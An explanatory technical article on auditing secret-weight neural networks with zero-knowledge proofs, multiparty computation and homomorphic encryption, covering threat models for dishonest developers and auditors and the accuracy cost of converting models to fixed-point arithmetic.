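# Auditing neural networks with multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs

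## What a cryptographic audit is and the ideas it rests on

A cryptographic audit checks a claim about a neural network while its owner keeps the contents secret. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A large language model (LLM), a network that reads and writes text, can have billions of weights. Companies often keep the weights private, partly for commercial reasons and partly, with the largest models, out of concern about safety. Outsiders can still test such a network with three families of cryptographic tools: zero-knowledge proofs, secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption.

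Suppose a company announces that its model correctly answers 95% of the questions in a public medical exam, and a health regulator wants to check this. The company is the developer, which holds the secret weights, and the regulator is the auditor, which checks the claim. The developer will not hand over the weights, and the auditor will not take the developer's word. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that outsiders mostly have to take such results at face value, and that a dishonest developer can make up the answers or the average.

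The auditor could put the exam questions to the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send text to the model and receive replies. But the auditor would not know which model had produced the replies, or whether hospitals will get the same one next month. And many high-risk systems, such as résumé screeners and models that police forces use internally, have no public API.

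Customers have a practical reason to doubt which model replied, because a provider saves money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a customer could detect this. One cheap substitute is a quantised copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision. The researchers trained text classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantised copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, classifiers of the same design had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Questions from a public medical exam would be easy to recognise.

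Better statistical tests have followed. In *KBF* (2026), an auditor collects questions to which the genuine model gives stable answers, preferring those on which a cheaper model disagrees, and then puts them to the suspect service. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one call per question. Such tests compare the suspect service with a trusted copy of the genuine model. In the regulator's case there is no such copy, because only the party under suspicion has the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026) still treats substitution as a hard problem for anyone who sees only the outputs.

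In the cryptographic version of the audit, the developer first publishes a short value that commits it to a particular set of weights, then proves that those weights produce the exam score, and later proves that the same weights answered a hospital's query. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar case in which a bank must show an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model, and the verdict is either compliant or non-compliant. The audit predicate is the exact yes-or-no condition that determines the verdict. For the medical exam, it could be "error on these questions is at most 5%".

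### A neural network as arithmetic

All this is possible because a neural network, however large, is a list of multiplications and additions with a few other functions in between. Take a single layer with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are 2 and 1, the weights for the first output are 3 and −1, and the weights for the second are −2 and 1:

- first output: 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5
- second output: (−2) × 2 + 1 × 1 = −3

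The layer then applies a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives 5 and 0. These become the inputs of the next layer. A real layer does the same with thousands of inputs.

The example also shows why an audit has to hide more than the weights. Anyone who can feed in 1 and 0 and see the two sums learns the weights 3 and −2. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about the training of language models, the developer therefore keeps every intermediate value secret too.

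Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of similar blocks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, set out the parts of a block. Its first part, attention, lets each token draw on the others. The network multiplies the matrix of tokens by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes

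softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. Each entry of Q·Kᵀ is a score for how much one token should draw on another. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new value is the average of the values in V, weighted by these shares. The second part of the block is a pair of ordinary layers with a nonlinear function between them, often GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Around both parts sits layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers, divides by the standard deviation and rescales the result.

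Each run of the model ends with a score for every possible next token. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs. South and colleagues need one proof per run, although the developer can generate the whole reply normally first and then produce the proofs in parallel.

Cryptographic tools handle additions and multiplications directly. Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation also need exponentials, divisions and square roots, so designers have to approximate these functions or replace them with simpler ones. These nonlinear functions take up most of the running time, more than 85% in one multiparty baseline that Li and colleagues cite.

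### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Computers normally run networks in floating point, which rounds each result to a limited number of significant digits, but the cryptographic tools work with whole numbers from a finite set. An audit therefore starts by converting the network to fixed-point arithmetic, which represents real numbers as scaled integers. With a scale of 100, for example, the weight 0.37 becomes 37. Rounding and using simplified functions change the network's behaviour a little, and the difference between the converted network and the original is called the fidelity gap.

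The finite set is usually the remainders modulo a prime number. Modulo 101, one keeps only the remainder after division by 101, as a clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. The numbers run from 0 to 100, and 100 stands for −1 because adding 1 to it gives 101, which is 0 again. The layer from above now reads:

- first output: 3 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 106, which leaves 5
- second output: 99 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 199, which leaves 98, and 98 stands for −3

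The answers are right as long as the true values stay between −50 and 50, and real systems use a modulus large enough for their networks. But modular arithmetic has no built-in way to tell which of two numbers is larger. To apply ReLU, a protocol must determine that 98 stands for a negative number and 5 does not, and no single addition or multiplication can do that.

A prime modulus makes it possible to divide by any number except 0. With a modulus of 101, for example, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Using a finite set of numbers also makes it possible to hide a secret perfectly. If someone adds a random number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, to a secret, the result modulo 101 is equally likely to be any of the 101 values, whatever the secret was. Some protocols use a power of two or another modulus,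 but they rely on much the same kind of masking.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing them. Suppose Ana wants to prove after a football match that she predicted the result. Before the match, she puts "home win" and a long random number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string, and sends Ben the string. After the match, she reveals the prediction and the number, and Ben recomputes the string. She cannot change her prediction, because nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. Without the random number, Ben could hash "home win", "away win" and "draw" before the match and see which one fits. Weights also need a random number. *zkLLMPoT* notes that a row of quantised weights takes few possible values, so without one, an auditor who suspected a particular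 row could recompute its commitment and confirm the guess.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Ben is colour-blind and has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. Ana claims that they differ. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, Ana is always right. If they are the same, she can only guess, and she has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still does not know which ball is red. Ana is the prover and Ben is the verifier, the roles that the developer and the auditor play in an audit. Soundness is the guarantee that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability.

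*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined zero knowledge precisely, after a first version appeared in 1985. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything it sees on its own, just from knowing that the statement is true. One of the paper's examples is a numerical version of the ball game. The prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo some other number. The verifier secretly chooses to send either a random square or a random square times y, and the prover says which it was. If y were a square, the two kinds of message would look alike and the prover would have to guess. The paper then shows that this protocol can leak information. A verifier who breaks the rules can send the number 42 and learn whether 42 is a square, which it may have no way of computing alone. Ben could do the same by secretly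 using a third ball. Zero knowledge has to hold even against a verifier who cheats, and the paper gives a protocol that achieves this.

The key result for audits came in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, where Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming secure encryption exists. An NP statement is one that anyone could check quickly if they had the right evidence. For example, the evidence for the NP statement "There are weights that match this commitment and score 95% on this exam" is the weights.

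The ball game convinces only Ben, who knows that he swapped the balls at random. Most current systems use a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no back-and-forth, so a developer can publish it once for everyone. Applying zero-knowledge proofs to machine-learning computations is called zkML. The prover needs every input unencrypted (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), so a developer who proves a network's exam score sees the exam. The proof also usually reveals the network's architecture. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which describes a system for proving the result of an auditor's chosen function on hidden weights and training data, acknowledges that its system does this.

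### Computing on inputs that nobody shows

If the auditor wants to keep the questions secret as well, the two sides can use multiparty computation (MPC), a protocol by which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla earn 20, 30 and 35 thousand and want to know their total. In a step called secret sharing, each splits their salary, in thousands, into three random-looking pieces that add up to it modulo 101, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others.

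| | Ana holds | Ben holds | Carla holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of Ana's 20 | 77 | 15 | 29 |
| Pieces of Ben's 30 | 8 | 64 | 59 |
| Pieces of Carla's 35 | 50 | 90 | 97 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 34 | 68 | 84 |

They announce only the bottom row, and 34 + 68 + 84 = 186, which leaves 85 after subtracting 101. Nobody has seen anyone else's salary. The total still reveals something, since Ana can subtract her own 20 and learn that the other two earn 65 together. MPC hides only what the result does not imply. In an audit, the developer would split the weights and the auditor would split the questions. Each party can add pieces on its own, but multiplying two shared numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and running a language model involves a great many multiplications.

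Secure computation goes back to 1982, when Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer and learn nothing more. Micali and Rogaway (1991), in *Secure Computation*, trace the field to Yao's work and to a 1987 paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who used zero-knowledge proofs to make participants follow the protocol. Protocols still differ in how much cheating they can withstand. Some are secure only against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. Others also withstand malicious parties, which may depart from the protocol in any way. Li and colleagues found that private-transformer systems commonly assume semi-honest parties, an assumption that is hard to justify for a developer under audit.

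Yao also saw that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if its input were a different one. A developer could enter the weights of a better model than the one it sells, and the computation would still run correctly. MPC therefore needs to be combined with a commitment to the model's weights and a check that the weights entering the computation match it. Allen and colleagues observe that an ordinary MPC run also leaves no proof that a third party could verify later.

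Homomorphic encryption reaches a similar end with less communication between the parties. It allows computing on data without decrypting them, and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any number of steps. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares it to a jeweller who locks her gold in a glovebox, so that workers can make a ring without taking the gold out. He also gives a scheme simple enough to try by hand. The secret key is an odd number, say 1001. The key holder encrypts a 1 by adding a random multiple of the key to a small odd number, as in 3 + 17 × 1001 = 17,020, and encrypts a 0 by doing the same with a small even number, as in 2 + 25 × 1001 = 25,027. To decrypt, the key holder takes the remainder modulo 1001, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

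Someone without the key can now compute on the encrypted bits. The two ciphertexts add up to 42,047, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the key, 1001. The remainder is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, as 1 + 0 should. Their product, 425,959,540, leaves 6, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, as 1 × 0 should. Additions and multiplications of bits are enough to build any computation. But the remainders, which Gentry calls noise, grow as the computation proceeds. Multiplying six encryptions of 1 that each have a noise of 3 gives a noise of 729, more than half the key. Decryption subtracts the nearest multiple of 1001, gets −272, which is even, and returns 0 instead of 1. Gentry's 2009 breakthrough was bootstrapping, a way to reduce the noise. The worker runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data and gets a fresh ciphertext of the same message. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos had suggested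 in 1978 that encryption allowing any computation might be possible but had found no secure scheme.

The toy numbers are far too small to be safe. With the sample settings in Gentry's paper, a security parameter of 100 would make the encryption of a single bit about ten billion bits long. Later schemes are much more compact. In an audit, the auditor would encrypt the exam questions, the developer would run the model on the ciphertexts, and only the auditor could read the answers. However, the developer could still run the wrong model. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that homomorphic encryption alone provides no means of verification.

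An alternative to cryptography is the secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that attests which code it runs. Its overhead, the time or money a protected run takes divided by that of a normal run, is small. But its guarantee depends on the chip maker, and Allen and colleagues add that whoever houses the machine must protect it from physical attack. An auditor who accepts both conditions may not need cryptographic methods.

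### The first neural networks

Researchers applied all three families to neural networks within about two years, and each time they had to change the network. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) classified encrypted images of handwritten digits. Its encryption scheme supported only addition and multiplication, so it used squaring as the nonlinear function. In *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017), data owners split their records between two servers, which trained regression models and small neural networks on the pieces. It replaced the exponentials in softmax with ReLU. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) let a client check that an untrusted cloud server had run a network correctly, again with squaring as the nonlinear function. The client knew the weights, so the system proved correctness without keeping the model secret.

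Work combining the two has grown since. Peng and colleagues analyse 27 representative zkML studies from June 2017 to August 2025 and sort them by what the developer proves: that training followed the declared procedure, that a reported test score is genuine, or that a single answer came from the declared model. The regulator in the medical example needs the second kind of proof for the exam and the third for each later answer it wants to check.

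## Stating the audit question and who might cheat

Before choosing among these tools, the developer and the auditor have to agree on a true-or-false statement and on who may see each thing it mentions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) splits such a statement into a public part, which both sides see, and a witness, the evidence that only the developer holds.

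### Writing the question down

For the medical exam, the public part is the exam itself, the highest error rate that the regulator accepts, called t, and the commitment to the weights. The witness is the weights, called h, and the random number that went into the commitment. The statement is true if two conditions hold:

- wrong answers of h on the exam ÷ number of questions ≤ t
- h and the random number give the published commitment

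With 200 questions and t = 5%, the model may get at most ten wrong. Without the second condition, the developer could prove the exam score of any model it chose. A program also has to grade the answers, so the exam might count an answer as right if the model gives its highest score to the correct letter.

The two sides also decide how much the result reveals. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a system for testing models on private questions, describes audits that output a single bit, pass or fail. The exact score reveals slightly more about the weights, and the full list of the model's replies reveals much more. Publishing a zkSNARK also reveals the verdict to hospitals and competitors.

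Other properties need other predicates. Luck and colleagues give one for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares a model's acceptance rates for two groups. Suppose a résumé screener selects 60 of the 200 men in a test set and 24 of the 100 women. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the model fails if the maximum permitted gap is 5 percentage points. Checking this predicate requires each applicant's group but not the correct decision for each applicant.

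Some tests have to stay secret, because questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous details and a test stops being informative once its questions end up in a model's training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that an auditor who uses the developer's API shows the developer every question in plain text. They used a secure enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, including some on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The audit question can be stated the same way for cryptographic tools.

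If the test is secret, the statement becomes a calculation on two private inputs, the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, a 2018 paper on buying and selling models, writes this calculation as Eval(T, M), the score of model M on test T. Because neither side sees the other's input, the seller cannot fit the model to the test, and the buyer cannot tailor the test to make that model fail. Only the commitment to the weights, the grading rule and the pass mark remain public.

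Who learns the result matters more here, because a developer who received the exact score after each of many attempts could tune its model to the hidden questions. Trask and colleagues' system lets the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the result. In the Gemini test, staff of the auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, graded the replies themselves. An auditor who relies on human graders has to see the replies, but a fixed grading rule can run inside the protocol and reveal only the total score.

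A claim about training may need no test. Luck and colleagues write it as h = Train(S), where S is the training data together with any random choices made during training. The training procedure is public, as are two commitments, one to the weights and one to S. The witness is the weights, S and the random numbers behind the commitments. The data may include private records of patients who take no part in the audit. The auditor learns that the declared procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights, but not whether the data are genuine, because the developer chose them. An auditor can also combine conditions, for example that the developer followed the procedure and that the model's error rate on a test is at most t.

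### What each party could do

In an audit, a semi-honest developer would save all the messages it receives and try to work out the auditor's questions from them. A curious auditor would do the same to learn the weights. A malicious developer may enter different weights, change a message halfway through or quit before the audit is finished.

Feng and Yang (2022) explain in *Concretely efficient secure multi-party computation protocols* that efficient protocols usually offer only "security with abort", which means that a cheating party can receive its own result and then stop the others from receiving theirs. No two-party protocol can prevent this for every calculation. A developer that learned its model had failed the audit could therefore cut the connection before the auditor received the verdict, then blame a network fault. To address this, the audit agreement can specify that only the auditor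 receives the verdict, or that an unfinished run counts as a failure.

Auditors can be malicious too. *SEEK* (2022) describes an attack on fast protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties. The client secretly shifts values inside the network while it runs, watches how the final output changes and works out the weights. This recovers the weights more effectively than attacks on a model that runs without such a protocol, so a badly chosen protocol can make them easier to steal. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) identifies a similar risk in its own system, where the client supplies intermediate values that no real text would produce. It proposes adding commitments and proofs, and stopping the run if a proof fails.

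An auditor could also use a bad test. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the test's owner commit to every question, after which an inspector opens a random sample. If more than 5% of the questions were faulty, the chance that 100 random ones would all look sound is less than about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The owner must then prove that it gives the model the same test it committed to, since it could otherwise show the inspector good questions and give the model others.

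*The Round Complexity of Secure Computation Against Covert Adversaries* (Choudhuri, Goyal and Jain, 2020) defines covert parties as those who may try to cheat but do not want to be caught, which places them between semi-honest and malicious parties. Protocols against covert parties detect cheating with a fixed probability. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin (2020) study publicly verifiable versions, in which honest parties also obtain a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and that a regulator could use in court. But if a protocol catches only half of all attempts, a developer whose product depends on passing the audit may still cheat.

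### Collusion

Secret sharing protects a number only as long as the holders of the pieces do not pool them. Feng and Yang describe a common scheme for three servers. To share the weight 37 modulo 101, the developer picks three random-looking pieces, say 80, 20 and 38, whose sum is 138, which equals 37 modulo 101. Server A gets 20 and 38, server B gets 80 and 38, and server C gets 80 and 20. Each server lacks one piece, so it learns nothing about the weight on its own, but any two servers together hold all three pieces and can recover it.

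Protocols built on this scheme need an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. With three servers, at most one can be corrupt. If the developer runs one server and the auditor another, the developer needs to collude only with the operator of the third to read the secret questions and falsify the verdict. Using three servers also gives no protection if one cloud company hosts all of them and reads their memory. The same danger exists with two servers if one company hosts both the developer's and the auditor's machines, because it then holds both sides' pieces.

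The operators should therefore have different interests and separate machines. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a Danish auction of sugar beet contracts in which the three parties represented the only company that processed beets, the farmers' association and a team of researchers. The farmers did not want the company to see their bids, so they had good reason not to collude with it. *SEEK* warns, however, that three parties who will not collude are hard to find. In the Gemini test, Google was both the developer and the cloud host. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they also relied on Google's services to verify the enclave, so they had to trust the company more.

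### A semi-honest protocol against a developer who wants to pass

Suppose the regulator keeps its exam secret and runs it with a two-party protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties. The developer and the auditor hold shares of every intermediate value and, at the end, of the verdict, which is 1 for pass and 0 for fail. If the model fails, the developer's share might be 40 and the auditor's 61, which add up to 101, or 0 modulo 101.

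Now the developer has to send its share to the auditor, and it sends 41 instead of 40. The auditor adds 41 and 61, gets 102, subtracts 101 and reads 1. The model has passed. Nothing looks wrong to the auditor, because a share is a random number and 41 is as likely as 40. The developer did not need to know a single exam question. It needed to know only that its model would fail, which it could find out beforehand on similar exams. (Had the model passed, the total would have been 2, which is neither verdict.)

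This attack doesn't violate the protocol's guarantees, which hold only for parties who follow the rules. Feng and Yang note that shares of this kind need authentication codes to withstand malicious parties. Such a code is a check value calculated with a key the developer does not know, so an altered share almost certainly fails the check. This protection adds overhead, and De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name high overhead, especially when guarding against malicious parties, as one reason few real applications use MPC.

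The repaired protocol still cannot stop the developer from entering other weights, as Yao saw. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to earlier systems that were secure against malicious parties. In *Fusion*, the client makes several copies of each of its questions, adds public questions whose answers it knows, and shuffles them all. The server cannot tell the questions apart. To cheat unnoticed, it would have to answer the public questions well and give the same wrong answer to every copy of one of the client's own questions.

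Questions with known answers work against a provider who secretly uses a poor model. In the medical exam, however, a developer under audit is tempted to enter an excellent model and sell a worse one, and the excellent model would answer those questions correctly. In a test for knowledge of biological weapons, a pass may mean a low score, so the developer would rather enter a model that knows less than the one it sells. Questions with known answers therefore cannot replace the check against the commitment.

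### Protecting users and auditing developers

An auditor could easily make this mistake, because most papers on private inference (running a model on inputs that its owner cannot see) aim to protect users. Evans and colleagues describe the standard set-up, in which a client sends a request to a server that holds a trained model. The server does not see the request, the client does not see the model, and only the client receives the answer. *SoK* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of private inference for transformers, also describes the field's purpose as protecting sensitive data and model parameters.

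When a patient sends symptoms to a diagnostic service, it can be reasonable to assume that the provider is semi-honest. The patient worries that the provider will read the symptoms but expects it to try to answer well, because it wants to keep its customers. In an audit, the developer gains from a wrong answer, and the auditor is there to check its honesty. The regulator also needs a verdict that other people can rely on later, about one fixed model, while the patient needs only a reply.

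A paper with "malicious" in its title may still assume that one party follows the protocol. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) offers secure inference against malicious clients but assumes that the server with the model is semi-honest. This suits a company that sells predictions and fears that customers will steal its weights. An auditor needs protection against a cheating server instead, and so has to check which party the designers allowed to cheat.

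### Matching the tool to the situation

The table assumes that the developer has already published a commitment to its weights.

| Situation | Tool | What stays hidden | What a dishonest developer can still do | What a cloud host could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, secret weights | Zero-knowledge proof | The weights. The developer sees the questions | Cannot prove a false score, but can train on questions it sees before committing | See the weights, if it runs the prover's machines |
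| Secret questions, secret weights, two parties | MPC between developer and auditor | Both sides' inputs | Falsify the verdict if the protocol is only semi-honest; enter other weights unless the protocol checks the commitment | Recover both inputs, if it hosts both parties |
| Secret questions, secret weights, three servers | MPC with an honest majority | Both sides' inputs, while no two servers collude | As above, and falsify the verdict with the help of a second server | Recover both inputs, if it hosts two servers |
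| Secret questions, developer runs the model | FHE with the auditor's key | The questions, from whoever computes. The weights stay with the developer | Run another model, unless it also proves which one it used | See the weights but not the questions |
| Claim about training, secret data and weights | Zero-knowledge proof of training | The data and the weights | Cannot lie about the procedure, but can choose misleading data | See the data and the weights, if it runs the prover's machines |

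In the MPC rows, all participants know the model's architecture. Rajore and colleagues explain that MPC systems such as the one they use require this.

With FHE, who could cheat depends partly on who holds the key. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes the reverse of the arrangement in the table, with the auditor computing on encrypted weights it never sees. The developer would hold the key and decrypt the result. It could report a different result, so the auditor would need proof of correct decryption.

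## Converting the model to exact arithmetic and measuring the difference

A cryptographic audit's verdict applies to the fixed-point version of the network, so the auditor needs to know how much that version differs from the network customers use.

### Why floating point is awkward

A floating-point number consists of a few significant digits and an exponent, as in 1.37 × 10⁻¹. To add two such numbers, a processor lines up their exponents, adds the digits, shifts the result back into standard form and rounds it. A chip does this in one instruction, but a proof has to account for every step. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares integer and floating-point proofs for the seven weight matrices in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model with 48 blocks. Proving the seven multiplications for a single token took 95 seconds with integers and would take an estimated 33.9 hours with floating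 point, nearly 1,300 times as long. At that rate, the whole model would take about 67 days. The floating-point proof would also need 73 to 139 times as much memory.

Floating-point results also depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

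A graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the kernel (the routine that does the calculation) and on how many requests the server handles together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving the output of models with public weights, gives these as reasons why floating-point inference has no single answer. A proof needs exactly one correct result for each input, but the same network can reply differently to the same prompt, even if it always picks the token with the highest score.

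### Rounding a weight and changing a word

With 8 fractional bits, the fixed-point scale is 256. The weight 0.137 becomes 35.072, which rounds to 35. Since 35/256 is about 0.1367, the rounding error is about 0.0003.

The network multiplies this weight by an activation (a value that passes between layers) of 12.4, which is stored as 3,174. The product is 35 × 3,174 = 111,090. Its scale is 256 × 256, so the system has to divide by 256 before the next layer, or the numbers would grow with every multiplication. The division gives 433.9, which rounds to 434, and 434/256 is 1.6953. The exact product is 1.6988, so the error has grown to 0.0035. Some protocols truncate, dropping the fraction instead of rounding, which would give 433, or 1.6914, and roughly double the error.

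Errors of this size matter when two tokens have similar scores, or logits. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 1.6988 and the logit for "no" is 0.338 × 5 = 1.690. The original model answers "yes". In fixed point, 0.338 becomes 87 and 5 becomes 1,280. Their product divided by 256 is 435, so the logit for "no" becomes 435/256 = 1.6992, while the logit for "yes" becomes 1.6953. The converted model answers "no" and generates every later token from text that includes that answer.

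### Rounding and overflow inside the protocols

Modular arithmetic has no operation for dividing and rounding, so in a proof the developer supplies the rounded result and proves that it is right. Suppose the developer must prove, modulo 101, that 37 ÷ 4 rounds down to 9. It supplies the quotient 9 and the remainder 1, and the proof system checks that 4 × 9 + 1 = 37 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 3. But a dishonest developer could supply 34 and 2 instead, because 4 × 34 + 2 = 138, which equals 37 modulo 101. The proof system rules this out by also checking that the quotient is at most 25.

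Solberg sets limits of this kind for every operation in Sable. The system works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, which keeps each step fast but leaves little room for large values. Weights and inputs to a matrix multiplication are integers from −127 to 127, and each output sums at most 32,768 products, so the total stays below 529 million and cannot wrap around.

Multiparty computation has a different problem, because the parties must round a number that none of them can see. In the early system *SecureML*, each server rounds its own piece. Suppose two servers share 1,234 modulo 10,000 as 5,678 and 5,556, and want to drop the last two digits. The first server keeps 56. The second treats its piece as 5,556 − 10,000 = −4,444 and keeps −44. The results add up to 12, as they should. If the pieces are 1,000 and 234, however, the servers get 10 and −97, which add up to −87. This happens in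 about 12% of the possible ways to split 1,234. Real systems make such errors extremely unlikely by choosing a modulus much larger than the values, but a small error in the last digit remains common.

### Softmax, GELU and normalisation

Proof systems often handle nonlinear functions with lookup tables. Both sides know the table, and the developer proves that each input-output pair is a row in it. Sable's table for the exponential has about 8.4 million rows. Each output is e raised to a negative power, multiplied by 1,024 and rounded.

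To apply softmax to the scores 2, 1 and 0, the system subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the differences 0, 1 and 2, which gives 1,024, 377 and 139. These add up to 1,540, so the shares are 0.6649, 0.2448 and 0.0903, compared with exact values of 0.6652, 0.2447 and 0.0900. A score more than about 7.6 below the highest gets a share of exactly zero, because its table entry rounds to 0. Sable uses further tables for the division in softmax, the square root in normalisation and SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU.

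CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate real numbers, cannot directly look up values in a table, so designers replace each nonlinear function with a polynomial. One approximation of e to the power x divides x by 64, adds 1 and squares the result six times. For x = −1, it gives 0.365, compared with the exact value of 0.368. But it works only over a limited range. For x = −200, it gives about 9 × 10²⁰, although the exact value is practically zero. CKKS also adds a little random noise to every result, so two encrypted runs of the same prompt can differ slightly. Multiparty protocols use polynomials too, often a separate one for each part of the range.

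### Very large activations

Language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, and these make it hard to choose a scale. Suppose a row contains 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and 200, and the system stores it as integers from −127 to 127. Fitting 200 into that range requires a large step between integers. With a step of 2, 200 becomes 100 and the other three values all round to 0.

Solberg handles large activations by multiplying the activations by a fixed random rotation and building the opposite rotation into the next weights. Without rounding, the network's output would stay the same. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 5,120 activations per token, the rotation spreads a single value of 200 into pieces of about 2.8 each, so the system can round to much finer steps.

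The developer also has to set ranges in advance for some values by running sample text through the model, but this can miss the largest activations. Some tokens produce much larger activations at the start of a prompt than anywhere else, so Solberg ran every token in the vocabulary as the first one and widened the ranges to fit all the results.

If a value still falls outside its range, Sable's integer model has no defined output and an honest developer cannot produce a proof. Solberg looked for such cases in three models, using 3.45 million tokens of ordinary prompts and 160 sequences chosen to cause them, and found none. Solberg acknowledges that someone who knows the weights could still search for one. In an audit, the developer knows the weights and would like to avoid some questions, so the agreement should count a question without a proof as a failure. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next*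 that missing proofs leak information, since whether a proof exists depends on hidden activations.

### How far converted models depart from the originals

Solberg compared three Qwen language models with their integer versions. The originals run in BF16, a common 16-bit floating-point format. On the test text of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both versions predicted the next token from the same preceding text at each of 296,815 positions. Solberg also compared them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, here with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. These are Solberg's own measurements, and the scripts are public.

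| Model | Perplexity, integer version against original | Positions with the same top token | MMLU score, original → integer | GSM8K score, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% higher | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% higher | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% higher | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

The exam scores fall by less than two points, although the top token differs at 11% to 18% of positions. Ordinary 8-bit compression changes the model's predictions much less. An 8-bit floating-point copy of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 95.5% of positions, and its perplexity was 0.7% higher.

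When Solberg computed softmax in floating point and left the rest of Qwen2.5-32B in integers, the perplexity gap did not shrink, so the softmax lookup table was not the cause. Storing the queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap. Solberg estimates that this change would make proofs take about 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long for 16,384. In Qwen3-32B, the largest loss came from rounding the input to the last matrix of each block, so a developer cannot assume that a fix for one model will work on another.

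Small disagreements add up over a long reply. If two versions agree on each token with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the other tokens, they agree on all of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 86.3% agreement, only about 5% of 20-token replies would be identical. Real replies should match somewhat more often, because a model usually predicts its own text better than Wikipedia, and because disagreements cluster where the model is unsure.

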